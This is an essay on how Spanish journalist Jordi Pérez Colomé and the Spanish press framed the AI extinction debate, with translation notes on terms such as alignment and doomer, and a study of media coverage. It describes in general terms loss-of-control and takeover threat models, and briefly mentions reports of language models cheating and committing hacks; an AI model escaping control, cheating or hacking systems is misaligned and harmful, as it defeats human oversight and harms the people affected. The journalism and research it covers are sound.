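# Jordi Pérez Colomé and the AI safety debate in Spanish

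## Who is Jordi Pérez Colomé, and what do his articles show about AI risk?

Jordi Pérez Colomé is a Spanish journalist who has covered technology for the daily newspaper El País since at least 2022. He writes in part about the dispute over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Researchers and company heads conduct that dispute mostly in English, through open letters, essays, interviews and posts on Twitter. People who follow AI mainly in Spanish learn about much of it from reporters, who decide which letters matter, which critics to call and how to translate the terms. They depend on those decisions more than readers who can easily check the original sources.

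According to CCCB's *Jordi Pérez Colomé*, a profile that the Barcelona cultural centre updated in March 2022, he has degrees in journalism and Italian philology and a master's in international relations. He directed the cultural review El Ciervo, and in 2008 he started a blog, Obamaworld. He used it to raise money from the public to report on the Arab Spring, which CCCB describes as Spain's first crowdfunding for such coverage. He won the José Manuel Porquet award for digital journalism in 2012 and the Letras Enredadas prize in 2014. He has written six books and taught at several universities, including the University of Barcelona, Pompeu Fabra and Carlos III in Madrid. The latest evidence of his job is from July 2023, when the journal Cuadernos de Periodistas published his article *La influencia de la IA en el periodismo será grande* (2023) and listed him as a technology reporter at El País.

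### The dispute over AI risk

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm their makers do not intend. One part of it is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals and values people intend it to have. In a Spanish essay on global catastrophic risks, Moreno Casares argues that this is difficult because the people who set the goals do not always know what they want or how to convey it. For example, someone who would like to be fit may stay in front of the television when it is time to exercise. The preferences of many other people, and their interactions with one another, make the problem worse.

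Shahar Avin, a researcher who designs scenarios of human extinction, argues in Fundación Bankinter's *What if AI spirals out of control?* that a dangerous AI need not want to destroy anyone. It might pursue goals that clash with human ones, in a way that nobody could reverse. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, because people might then be unable to correct the mistake. Paul Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and joined its board in September 2026. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he predicts that "we will permanently lose control" of such AI if alignment does not improve, and that most people could then die.

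Researchers call a danger of this size an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Many insiders give their estimate of it as a "p(doom)", or probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that no scientific method exists for setting that number, and that some people mean literal extinction by it while others include the collapse of civilisation. Two people who both say 10% may therefore be estimating the probability of different outcomes.

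Some sceptics doubt that AI threatens human survival, while others think that the fear distracts from present harms. Cristian Canton, who leads AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre and used to work at Meta, makes the first objection. In an article by del Castillo (2026), *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*, he says that AI "is not going to kill us all" and that the real risk is misuse by people with bad intentions. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes the second. It grants that very capable systems could pose extreme risks, but puts more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources. Other critics object to the ideas behind the fear. According to an essay in the magazine Prospect, the scholars Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres link it to a family of beliefs common in the AI industry, from transhumanism (the hope of enhancing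 human beings beyond their biology) to longtermism (the view that the welfare of far-future generations should weigh heavily today). When a reporter quotes "a sceptic" without saying which objection that person holds, readers miss part of the disagreement.

### Four tests of a frame

A frame is the selection and emphasis by which a report suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. A reporter can frame a story without stating an opinion or getting a fact wrong. Four tests help to bring the frame out:

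- whom the reporter quotes, and how prominently
- whether a disputed claim gets a reply
- what the reporter names as the cause
- which remedy the reporter puts before the reader

The answers may conflict, since an article can quote more people from one camp but give its opening paragraphs to the other. Reporters don't necessarily hold the views they quote. Headlines need particular care because editors often write them.

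The evidence below comes from two of Pérez Colomé's articles on AI, both from mid-2023. They are a small fraction of what a daily newspaper reporter produces.

### The "doomsday manifestos", June 2023

Pérez Colomé (2023) discussed two public appeals in *Why are the people who pushed for artificial intelligence now signing so...*, which the English edition of El País published on 3 June 2023. The March 2023 letter, promoted by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asked for a six-month halt to AI research. More than 30,000 people signed it, led by Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The 22-word statement of 30 May placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 350 people signed it, first among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work behind modern AI. The heads of the leading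 companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom the English edition misnames Daniel.

Pérez Colomé arranges the story as five questions and gives sceptics the first answers. He begins with the award's third winner, Yann LeCun, who did not sign. LeCun argues that superhuman AI does not exist, and that until someone has a basic design for a machine as clever as a dog, "discussing how to make it safe is premature". Pérez Colomé supports this with an interview in which Altman admits that OpenAI would have to extend its GPT models in large ways that it had no ideas for yet. This was effective in 2023 because it set a signatory's own doubts beside his alarm. The argument is weaker now, because by September 2026 Altman was telling Axios that models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities".

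In the article's most pointed passage, Pérez Colomé asks whether the warnings are a smokescreen. A few days before the May statement, Altman and two colleagues published an essay in which they compared the risks of existing models to those of other internet technologies and urged lawmakers to concentrate on far more powerful future systems. On his European tour, Altman said in London that OpenAI might withdraw ChatGPT from the continent if the European Union over-regulated; one option under discussion would have forced companies to disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. Altman took the threat back days later. Pérez Colomé draws "one possible explanation" from these events, which is that the companies would rather have politicians debate a future doomsday than pass laws that bind them now. Jake Browning, a philosopher of AI at New York University, adds that if lawmakers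 come to see the models as incomprehensible, they will need the companies' own experts to help them write the rules.

The sequence is good evidence of a motive but weaker evidence that anyone was pretending, since a person can fear a technology and also want to write the rules for it. Pérez Colomé offers a stronger clue elsewhere in the piece, where he notes that the company heads signed the May statement but had not signed the March letter. The May statement committed them to nothing as demanding as a pause, and he thinks they clearly didn't sign the letter because they did not want to pause their research.

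The article then turns to harsher criticism from Gebru and Torres. Gebru, whom Google dismissed after she warned about bias and other dangers in AI models, calls the talk of extinction "almost like a coordinated cyberattack" that draws attention from the organisations doing harm now. Torres says the focus on a mysterious future mind gives the companies "a kind of free rein". Gebru also personally attacks the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*. The article includes no reply from him, nor one from OpenAI to the smokescreen theory. It quotes Altman only from his public statements and writing.

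Pérez Colomé only then turns to the possibility that the signatories mean what they signed. He calls this the most explicit reason for signing and devotes the longest of the five parts to it. El País had put the question to ten academics who had signed, and he names eight of them. He sorts their reasons into four groups.

One concern is the speed of development. Andrew Briggs, an emeritus professor of nanomaterials at Oxford, says that a danger that seemed fanciful not long ago has become urgent, and Juan Pavón of the Complutense University of Madrid says that AI is developing faster than our understanding of it. Another concern is ignorance of how the systems work. Alessandro Saffiotti, a computer scientist at Örebro in Sweden, worries that people will let programs they do not understand control power plants, financial transactions or weapons. Henning Grosse Ruse-Khan, a law professor at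 Cambridge, sees no realistic way to predict the consequences.

Pérez Colomé gives the argument from prudence the most careful treatment. He explains it with a gun whose magazine has room for 100 rounds and holds three bullets. Nobody would pull the trigger, and even someone unsure that the gun exists would want the bullets out. The argument needs only a small probability of disaster, provided that the loss would be total and final. Edoardo Gallo, a Cambridge economist, accepts it on those terms. He thinks the chance of extinction within 100 years is very low but is "pretty sure it's not zero". The astrophysicist Bojan Arbutina of Belgrade adds that if the threat turns out to be real, there will be no time to reconsider. Among these arguments, Pérez Colomé includes a reply from Browning, who rejects the premise. Browning does not think that superintelligence "makes sense as a concept", so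 an appeal to caution cannot settle the disagreement over whether there is any danger.

The remaining group rejects the choice between future and present dangers. Helena Matute, a psychologist at Deusto University in Bilbao, wants global agreements that cover all the risks and does not understand why some people feel entitled to decide which ones may be regulated. Michael Osborne, a professor of AI at Oxford, says his aim in raising existential threats is the opposite of dismissing short-term harm. He wants more control over a technology in the hands of a few opaque companies. Pérez Colomé ends with this direct answer to Gebru and Torres.

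The article includes more worried academics (eight) than critics (LeCun, Browning, Gebru and Torres), with Altman used to support both sides, but the critics are more prominent because they dominate three of the first four parts. The wording also favors the critics. The headline presents the story as a puzzle about motives, and the article uses "bombast" and "exaggerated manifestos" without quotation marks. An editor or translator may have chosen some of this wording, and the English edition doesn't show which Spanish terms Pérez Colomé used. The article offers commercial interest as an explanation for the warnings, and speed and ignorance as explanations for the danger. The remedies it mentions include a pause, European rules on privacy and copyright, a voluntary code of conduct and worldwide agreements, but Pérez Colomé doesn't recommend any of them himself.

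The word "alignment" does not occur, and nobody explains how a system might come to pursue a goal that its makers did not intend. This omission matters more than the number of voices. Arbutina comes closest to an explanation, remarking that a superintelligence could see people the way people see insects. Hinton and Bengio, who could have explained the technical worry, are mentioned as famous names but not quoted. A reader would learn that many scientists are afraid because AI is fast, opaque and unpredictable, but not why some of them expect a capable system to be hard to control. The remedies also leave out research on that problem.

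Two days after publication, Osborne called the article "nuanced and comprehensive" on Twitter and joked that he had somehow got the last word. His praise is some sign that a signatory felt fairly treated, although he was probably a lenient judge because the article ends with a quotation from him.

### ChatGPT in the newsroom, July 2023

His article in Cuadernos de Periodistas is about what AI will do to journalism and does not discuss extinction. Pérez Colomé describes his own tests of ChatGPT in the first person. He asked it for an account of the 1989 final of the Copa del Rey, Spain's football cup, in the style of the novelist Francisco Umbral. It produced a lush paragraph in which Real Madrid beat Barcelona. Madrid had actually played Valladolid, and he admits that he believed the error until he spent five minutes checking. Further attempts put Real Sociedad in the match, then gave the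 right teams but the wrong date and scorers. When he wrote that his boss would sack him if the facts were wrong, the reply contained an apology and more errors, and a later one gave advice on finding another job.

Pérez Colomé says that such errors will probably be solved or will matter less to people who know how to use the tool. He advises journalists to work out how much of their own job a machine could do, and gives match reports, celebrity obituaries and summaries of online press conferences as examples. He predicts no job losses in newsrooms during 2023, because organisations adapt slowly to new technology. The only expert he quotes is Madhumita Murgia, AI editor of the Financial Times, who argues that language models predict the next likely word and so cannot, in their current form, discover anything really new. She also thinks they are useful for gathering basic information and drafting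 headlines.

The four tests give a plainer result than in June. The problem is a machine that cannot always tell what is true and that puts pressure on routine work. The remedy is for each journalist and newsroom to set limits and check the output, and regulation plays no part. The closest the article comes to dread is a 2020 Guardian headline asking whether humans were scared yet, above a column written by an earlier GPT model. Pérez Colomé attributes the headline to typical English cockiness. The article does show that he expected the technology to improve and did not take its blunders in 2023 as proof that it was harmless hype. But an expectation about football results and newsroom routines does not show what he thinks about human survival, and he gives no estimate of that in either piece.

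### The events that followed

The two appeals are the only large events in the dispute that the June article deals with directly. It mentions Altman's European tour but not his stop in Madrid, where he met Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez on 22 May, according to La Moncloa's *The President of the Government of Spain advocates guaranteeing Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Both articles came out before November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman. Prospect describes that crisis as an apparent clash between "doomers", an informal and often dismissive name for people who think advanced AI may well destroy humanity, and "accelerationists", who want faster progress.

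They also predate the Spanish edition of Yudkowsky and Soares (2026), *Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos*, a book-length call to halt the race to superintelligence. In September 2026 the subject reached the general news in Spain. Público's *Dimite un ingeniero de Anthropic y OpenAI* (2026) reported an engineer's warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Five days later, Europa Press' *Los CEOs de Anthropic, OpenAI y SpaceX alertan sobre la IA* (2026) reported company heads' warnings of economic upheaval, loss of control and cyberattacks. It is unknown whether Pérez Colomé covered any of these events or Altman's day in Madrid.

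## Which Spanish words are used for alignment, safety and doom?

Little is known about how Pérez Colomé translates the vocabulary of AI risk. The English edition of his June 2023 article doesn't show the Spanish terms, and he had little need for them in his piece on newsrooms, which he wrote in Spanish. Few of the English terms have a single fixed equivalent in Spanish, and other writers' translations show the choices a reporter faces.

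| English | Spanish |
|---|---|
| alignment | *alineación*, *alineamiento* |
| control problem | *problema del control* |
| safety, security | *seguridad* |
| guardrails | *barreras de seguridad* (literal) |
| existential risk | *riesgo existencial*, *amenaza existencial*, *riesgo de extinción* |
| doomer, doom-laden | *catastrofista*, *apocalíptico* |
| rogue AI | *IA rebelde* |

### Alignment and control

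Spanish has two nouns for alignment, *alineación* and *alineamiento*. Both come from the verb *alinear*, to line up, and a newcomer can't tell from either what is supposed to line up with what. *Alineación de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Gómez, 2025), a paper from Uruguay's University of the Republic, uses *alineación*. That word also means a football team's line-up, and a hasty reader can misread it as *alienación*, alienation. *Alineamiento* is used in diplomacy, where *no alineamiento* was the policy of countries that joined neither side in the Cold War.

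The adjective can be clearer when the writer says what the AI is aligned with. In *El apocalipsis*, a February 2026 article for the magazine Letras Libres about technological visions of the end of the world, the philosopher Antonio Diéguez first mentions a "superinteligencia artificial no alineada" without explaining it. A reader might picture something neutral, like a non-aligned country. Later he makes the meaning plain by writing of one "alineada con nuestros intereses", aligned with our interests. He contrasts it with a superintelligence that is "descontrolada", out of control, although the two are not exact opposites. An AI could share people's goals and still be impossible to stop, and people might safely confine a badly aligned one.

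Writers can explain the idea without the term. The Spanish publisher of Yudkowsky and Soares tells readers that "una mínima desviación", a tiny deviation, is enough for these machines to develop goals of their own that conflict with ours. This explanation is more useful to a general reader than either noun, and it includes the step that Pérez Colomé's June article left out.

*Problema del control* appears in *Compatible con el ser humano: la IA y el problema del control*, the Spanish title of a book by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California. El Mundo's *Cómo regular el auge de la IA* (2023) presented the book as the fundamental work on the new situation. Control is an easier idea to understand than alignment, and "pérdida de control", loss of control, now appears in headlines such as Europa Press' *Expertos ante una posible pérdida de control de la IA* (2026).

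Losing control of AI can mean different things. The headline of a report for the news agency EFE by Mayo (2026), *La inteligencia artificial "se nos va de las manos"*, continues "pero ¿cómo y de qué manos?" (AI is getting out of hand, but how, and out of whose hands?). Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, used the same idiom to criticise the industry at a press briefing in September 2026. The briefing was held by SMC España, the Spanish member of a network that supplies journalists with expert comment. According to SMC España's *Inteligencia artificial, sus 'superpoderes' y el relato apocalíptico* (2026), Barro said that what is really getting out of our hands is the companies that lead AI. Russell means people's power over a machine, whereas Barro means the public's power over a firm. The first problem calls for technical research and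 the second for regulation, so readers who see only *control* in a headline cannot guess which remedy will follow.

### Safety, security and guardrails

English speakers roughly distinguish safety work, which guards against accidents and unintended behaviour, from security work, which guards against attackers. Spanish uses *seguridad* for both. *Los líderes del sector advierten sobre el 'riesgo de extinción'*, a text from UNAM, Mexico's national university, translates the Center for AI Safety as "Centro para la Seguridad de la IA", which would also be the translation of "Center for AI Security". In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to mark a turn towards crime and national security. Translated literally into Spanish, the old and new names are the same.

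Spanish speakers usually get round the problem by adding to the word *seguridad*, as Barro did twice at the briefing. He listed *ciberseguridad* among the risks worth worrying about, and he compared AI companies to carmakers that only add engine power and neglect *seguridad vial*, road safety. Diéguez uses the word when describing the data firm Palantir's work in *seguridad nacional*, and again when reporting the investor Peter Thiel's claim that the Antichrist will offer a frightened world "paz y seguridad". On its own, *seguridad de la IA* may suggest hackers, the police or the state to someone who has never heard of alignment. A reporter can prevent this by adding what the AI is supposed to be safe from.

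"Guardrails", the English metaphor for limits on what a system will do, also comes from the road. In *Artificial intelligence*, an interview in the English edition of the Catalan newspaper Ara, the speaker gives the English word and suggests "safety barriers" as a translation. An English text from a Catalan newspaper is weak evidence for Spanish usage. The literal Spanish would be *barreras de seguridad*, which again uses the ambiguous noun *seguridad*. Drivers in Spain call the object a *guardarraíl* or, informally, a *quitamiedos*, literally a "fear-remover".

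### Existential risk

*Riesgo existencial* is a word-for-word translation of "existential risk", and both Barro and Diéguez use it. Soriano Arnanz (2023) pairs "existential" with "catastrophic" in the title of a chapter on law, *La inteligencia artificial y otros riesgos catastróficos o existenciales*. The distinction is worth keeping because a catastrophe can kill millions of people without ending humanity's prospects.

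Newspapers often prefer *amenaza existencial* (existential threat). El Mundo applied it to Russell's view of his own discipline, and the Argentine daily La Nación used it in the headline *Inteligencia artificial, una amenaza existencial para la humanidad*. A threat sounds as though it has already arrived, whereas a risk may have a small probability, so a headline like this is stronger than the claim that AI might one day destroy us. *Riesgo de extinción* is more precise but narrower. It suits the May 2023 statement, but as a translation of "existential risk" it excludes a permanent collapse that people survive.

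Barro told the briefing that there is no basis today for saying that we are "a las puertas de un riesgo existencial" (at the gates of an existential risk). His wording blurs the difference between a disaster and the chance of one. Taken literally, he denied only that the danger is close. That is compatible with Edoardo Gallo's position in 2023 that there is a small chance of disaster, but a hurried headline writer could easily make the two men seem to contradict each other.

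*Superinteligencia* has recently become less reliable too. According to SMC España's *El artículo que ChatGPT no quiere que leas* (2026), President Trump has asked people to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and has ordered the change in databases such as PubMed, the medical research index. A Spanish reporter who translates an American official literally may now call an ordinary chatbot *superinteligencia*, a word Diéguez reserves for a future machine that might take control of everything.

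### Doomers

Spanish headlines tend to use words for an attitude, while "doomer" is a word for a person. Above Batalla's column *La IA, sus amos y nosotros* (2026), Público linked to a story in which Mark Zuckerberg distances himself from "catastrofismo de la IA". Europa Press quoted experts who warned against both "alarmismo" and indifference. SMC España used "relato apocalíptico" where its English edition has "doomsday narrative". *Distracción, 'marketing' y cero responsabilidades*, from the science news agency Agencia SINC, describes a "discurso apocalíptico" that serves as a smokescreen, a suspicion Pérez Colomé had raised in 2023.

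*Catastrofismo* and *alarmismo* are harsher than they look, because a reporter who uses them has already taken a side in the dispute. "Doomer" is a jeer, but one can still write that the doomers turned out to be right, whereas "the alarmists were right" is close to a contradiction, because an alarmist is someone who raises the alarm without good reason.

*Apocalíptico* makes a forecast sound like scripture, which is the effect Diéguez wants. He calls the current wave of predictions "milenarismo tecnológico" and draws on the historian David F. Noble, who traced the fascination with technology to Christian hopes of redemption. Diéguez never uses "doomer" in his essay. He introduces Yudkowsky as one of the writers most critical of how companies are developing AI, which is fairer than any of the labels. Leaving "doomer" in English would at least avoid the judgment implied by *alarmista*, but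 the writer would have to explain the word, and readers might take the whole debate for a dispute among Californians.

### One title, two translations

Translators have rendered the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* differently in Spanish. Ediciones Destino published the book on 4 March 2026 as *Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos*, literally "If someone creates it, we will all die". A month earlier, Diéguez had put his own version in brackets after the English title: "Si alguien la construye, morimos todos", or "If someone builds it, we all die".

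*Construir* is the direct translation of "build". People use it for bridges and reactors, which are built on sites that an inspector can visit, so it suits a book that asks governments to stop the work. *Crear* is broader and grander, and can be used for a company, a poem or, in Genesis, the heavens and the earth. Oddly, Diéguez chose *construir* and the publisher chose *crear*, although Diéguez is the one who finds old religious ideas throughout this literature.

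The translations also differ in tense. English normally puts this kind of prediction in the future, as in "if it rains, we will get wet". The present tense of "dies" makes the title sound like a law of nature, as in "if you heat ice, it melts". Diéguez keeps that effect with *morimos*. The publisher's *moriremos* is a forecast, which a reader may find easier to dispute. Taken alone, *todos moriremos* also states the ordinary fact that everyone dies eventually, whatever anyone builds. Diéguez partly avoids this by placing *todos* last, where a Spanish sentence usually has its main stress, so the emphasis falls on *all* of us.

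Both Spanish versions share some changes. "Everyone dies" is in the third person, whereas both Spanish verbs mean "we", which puts the reader among the dead. *Alguien* can mean "someone" as well as "anyone", so the Spanish is less clear that it makes no difference who builds the machine. That is a real loss, because the authors do not think the machine would be safe even if the right company built it. English "it" does not indicate what is being built, while *la* must refer to a feminine noun, such as *superinteligencia* or *bomba*.

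Neither translation softens the claim with a "might". Diéguez's is closer to the English, but Spanish readers will meet the other one in bookshops.

### Verbs for what a model does

The argument about wording that reached the Spanish press in September 2026 was more about verbs than nouns. In *Ni piensa ni conspira* ("It neither thinks nor conspires"), Arrilucea (2026) reported for Público on a meeting where scientists warned that the way people talk about AI tools can determine how much responsibility the companies take on. The meeting was very probably SMC España's briefing, which took place the day the article appeared.

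One of the speakers there was Ramón López de Mántaras, who founded the AI institute of Spain's national research council. He said that the extinction warnings contain marketing, distraction and "un intento de eludir responsabilidades" (an attempt to dodge responsibility). In his view, human-like descriptions make a product seem advanced, autonomous and powerful, which impresses investors and customers, so anthropomorphism "se convierte en publicidad" (becomes advertising). This is close to Público's point that a program's maker seems less answerable for what the program does if it seems to act on its own.

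The linguist Emily M. Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie make the same case about English in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*. They object to sentences such as "AI systems need more and more power every year", which leave out the people who build the systems and choose to run them. Pablo Sanguinetti, who teaches at IE University in Spain, argues in *We're talking about AI all wrong* that debates about regulation, education and jobs have a weak foundation until the wording improves.

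SMC España has collected phrases it considers misleading: models "alucinan" (hallucinate) and "hacen trampas" (cheat) and, worse still in its opinion, AI "se rebela" (rebels). It grants that science writers have always used such metaphors, calling genes selfish and writing that the immune system remembers a germ. But it argues that chatbots are a harder case because companies design them to seem intelligent, conscious and friendly, so a reader may take the metaphor literally. According to the South African technology site Stuff, an El País article also used such language, presenting the Chinese model DeepSeek as a "digital brain", though this is not evidence of Pérez Colomé's own style.

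People who fear AI have contributed to the problem. Jay Muñoz's translation of the Center for AI Safety's *Riesgos Catastróficos de la IA #5* (2023) renders "rogue AI" as "IA rebelde". A rogue system has escaped control, for whatever reason, but "rebelde" suggests that it has a grievance and a master to defy, which is the picture SMC España complains about.

The reply is that such verbs are often just the shortest way to describe what somebody observed. Critics partly agree. SMC España calls metaphors indispensable for a journalist. Bender and Inie (2026) call human-like wording a "shorthand" in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, and admit that their replacements can be longer and a little clunky, though they think the extra effort may be good for the writer. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London and colleagues went further in a paper in Nature, which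 Brogan introduces to general readers in *Altering our language can help us deal with the intelligence of chatbots*. They propose treating a chatbot's behaviour as role play. A reporter could then write that a chatbot lied or apologised without implying that it has a mind, much as a theatre critic writes that Hamlet hesitates.

The critics have the better case when a sentence leaves out the company. "The model broke into a database" gives the reader no one to hold to account, but "the company's model broke into a database" keeps the same verb and identifies who is responsible. Agencia SINC's summary supports this. The experts wanted people to call recent hacks "cibercrímenes" and wanted developers to bear direct legal responsibility. SINC's sentence reporting this demand refers to "hackeos cometidos por modelos de lenguaje" (hacks committed by language models), but still makes clear whom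 the experts wanted to hold liable.

A stronger version of the criticism is that bad wording causes the fear itself. SMC España quotes Leif Weatherby, who argued in the New York Times that the panic over runaway AI comes from a misleading way of thinking about these systems. That may explain some of the headlines, but a program without a mind could still do irreversible harm, which is the danger Shahar Avin describes. The warning about responsibility is a prediction about readers, so expert opinion alone cannot settle it. Testing it would require showing people the same incident described with and without the human-like verb, and asking them who should pay for the damage.

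## How do Spanish and English-language media balance alarm and doubt?

Pérez Colomé's June 2023 article is one of 2,705 texts in a study of how the Spanish press wrote about AI risk in the year after ChatGPT's launch. The study, *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (García-Orosa, González-Arias, Forja-Pena and colleagues, 2026), covers articles containing "IA", the Spanish abbreviation for AI, that six national outlets published between December 2022 and November 2023. El País supplied 255 of the texts and El Mundo 248. The free newspaper 20 Minutos and the online paper El Confidencial together supplied two-thirds of the sample, and ElDiario.es and Infolibre supplied the rest.

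### What six newspapers called a risk

The researchers searched the texts for *riesgo* (risk) and excluded phrases such as *capital de riesgo* (venture capital). They kept 547 statements that said who or what AI might harm, and sorted them on that basis.

| What AI might harm | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Civilisation and humanity | 27.7% |
| Individuals | 26.5% |
| The economy | 17.9% |
| Social groups | 10.4% |
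| Institutions | 8.6% |
| Technological systems and infrastructure | 8.0% |
| The environment | 0.9% |

The first line covers more than talk of extinction. The researchers put loss of control over superintelligence in the same category as autonomous weapons, espionage and disinformation campaigns, so extinction accounts for less than 27.7% of the statements. The study doesn't show how much less. Lost jobs appear under both individuals and the economy, which together make up 44%.

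El País used the vocabulary of risk more than any other newspaper in the sample except Infolibre. It had about 30 of these statements per 100 articles, compared with 77 in Infolibre, 20 across the whole sample and 13 in 20 Minutos. Longer articles may explain part of this, since they have more room for such language. The researchers did not break down the categories by newspaper, so it is unclear whether El País was writing about extinction, privacy or jobs.

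Statements about risk peaked in April (80), May (69) and November 2023 (100). In November, Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit, and OpenAI removed and then reinstated Altman. García-Orosa and colleagues link the rise in May to the 22-word statement on extinction. This is doubtful, because the statement came out on 30 May and most articles about it, including Pérez Colomé's, appeared in June. Hinton's departure from Google and Altman's testimony to the US Congress, both earlier in May, are more likely causes.

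The researchers also counted who voiced the warnings. Journalists made up 28.6%, governments and regulators 25.6%, companies 21.5% and academics 15.9%. Pérez Colomé's June article is unusual in quoting almost only academics. Nongovernmental organisations made up only 3.8%, but that understates their role, because nonprofits organised both the March letter and the May statement, which the study lists among the events that drove coverage. Newspapers probably credited the famous signatories instead. Pérez Colomé quoted an email in which the Future of Life Institute urged the letter's signatories to sign the statement too, because it was "essential to normalize and legitimize debate on the most serious risks".

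The study's subtitle refers to "risk amplifiers and mitigators", but the researchers quote both camps without counting them. They argue that some company representatives may be promoting distant dangers to avoid regulation now. Their evidence is mostly newspaper articles in which critics say so, which shows that people held this suspicion but doesn't establish that it was correct. The researchers also quote people with a stake in the industry who played the danger down. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, saw a "great hype cycle", and the investor Marc Andreessen wrote of an "AI risk cult". If business interests produced both the alarm and the reassurance, they cannot explain the alarm on their own.

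The count also misses articles that call AI an *amenaza existencial*, a phrase newspapers often use, but never use the word *riesgo*. The figures for El Confidencial include a mistake, since they show 111 passages containing the word "risk" but 282 about risk from AI, and the second group should be part of the first. The researchers did not record whether a warning got a reply or how prominently it appeared, which only individual articles can show.

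### The pause letter in El Mundo and El País

El Mundo gave three pages to the subject on 4 April 2023, days after the March letter appeared and Italy blocked ChatGPT. The reporter, Rodrigo Terrasa, begins with Stuart Russell's warning that a superior intelligence could be the last event in human history. He then quotes Óscar Cordón, a professor of AI at Granada, who says that worrying about superintelligence now is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Terrasa next turns to the other extreme, Yudkowsky's demand that the industry shut everything down, and places most experts somewhere between the two.

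The headline comes from one of them, José Ignacio Latorre, who wrote a book on ethics for machines. He says that halting development is not the solution, but he shares the worry that society and the legal system are unprepared, and he wants lawmakers to move faster. Cristina Urdiales, a robotics researcher in Málaga, complains that bananas from the Canary Islands carry a certification seal and AI systems do not. Ulises Cortés of the national supercomputing centre signed the March letter, but he talks about the decay of truth and the damage to democracy rather than extinction.

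The pictures are about disinformation too. El Mundo commissioned a group of satirists to make fake photographs of politicians, including one of Pedro Sánchez laughing in a bar with the opposition leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo. But the feature ends with Russell, who briefly explains the alignment problem by comparing AI to the genie of the lamp. It does what people ask, which may not be what they wanted, and the third wish is always to undo the first two.

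An interview with Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, fills much of the last page. He says the letter exaggerates, and that the loss of control people should worry about is AI remaining in the hands of big technology companies. He wants regulation and independent audits. He also complains that the media care more about what Elon Musk says than about scholars who have studied these questions for years.

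El Mundo's feature opens with alarm and Pérez Colomé's with doubt, and this order may affect readers' attitudes. García-Orosa and colleagues describe an experiment in which Choi found that balanced news about AI had a stronger effect on attitudes when the risks came before the benefits. Choi did not compare warnings with doubts about those warnings, so the result is only weak evidence about these two features.

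Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist who directs the research foundation ELLIS Alicante, questioned the pause in El País's opinion pages on 3 May 2023. In *La pausa en la inteligencia artificial*, Ortiz Ros (2023) recommended her article to readers of a journal for paediatricians. In the passage Ortiz Ros picked out, Oliver calls on society to define the ethical and political horizons of AI collectively, because AI is also a matter of rights, democracy and power. Oliver, Latorre and Coeckelbergh all doubted the pause and wanted more public control over AI.

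### First reports of Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had researched for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because neither company was acting responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Headline writers in Spain chose the most frightening line from the Anthropic engineer who resigned. Público, using an EFE news agency report, quoted "La IA podrá matarnos a todos al final de esta década" (AI will be able to kill us all by the end of this decade). La Voz de Asturias ran an EFE report by Javier Otazu Elcano, *Dimite un ingeniero de Anthropic por la falta de responsabilidad* (2026), with almost the same quotation. The headlines of El Plural's *El apocalíptico mensaje de un ex investigador de OpenAI y Anthropic* (2026) and Ara's *An Anthropic engineer resigns due to fear of AI* (2026) also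 include the threat to kill "us all".

American outlets chose other headlines. Nolan (2026) reported the story for the business magazine Fortune under the headline *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. The Philadelphia Inquirer used the same phrase in *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, has no quotation in its headline.

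Coxon made both a forecast about a technology, in the line about killing everyone, and an accusation against companies, in the line about gambling, in the same posts. The Spanish headlines with a date may also have had more force, because Choi found that people take AI's risks more seriously when a report presents AI as a near-future issue.

Some of the headlines also changed who was making the forecast. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Público's summary keeps this attribution, but its headline presents the belief as Coxon's own prediction. Huamani instead understated the claim, writing that "some" of those working on AI believe it could "threaten human life".

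The contrast between countries is uneven even in this small group. In its headline, La Voz de Asturias blames a lack of responsibility before it mentions death. Five hours after its first report, Público published a longer one, *La carrera de la IA genera pánico entre sus creadores* (Arrilucea, 2026), which placed Coxon in a series of people who had resigned over the companies' conduct. El Plural ran its story in a magazine section called Coctelera, near items about a Julius Caesar quotation and the Albacete fair.

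The reports by Ara and the Associated Press differ more in their body text than in their headlines. Ara adds a second alarmed source, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He says that Coxon is right, that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and that his concern is about future systems that improve themselves, not current models. Ara also reports that Coxon wanted coordination between the companies and a temporary ban on improving the models' capabilities. It includes no official reply from either company, though Hubinger says he thinks Anthropic is trying its best.

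Ara's subheading applies Hubinger's estimate, a chance of more than 10%, to the headline's "by the end of this decade". The Center for AI Safety (September 2026), in *AISN #81*, gives the same probability for the next ten years, a period more than twice as long.

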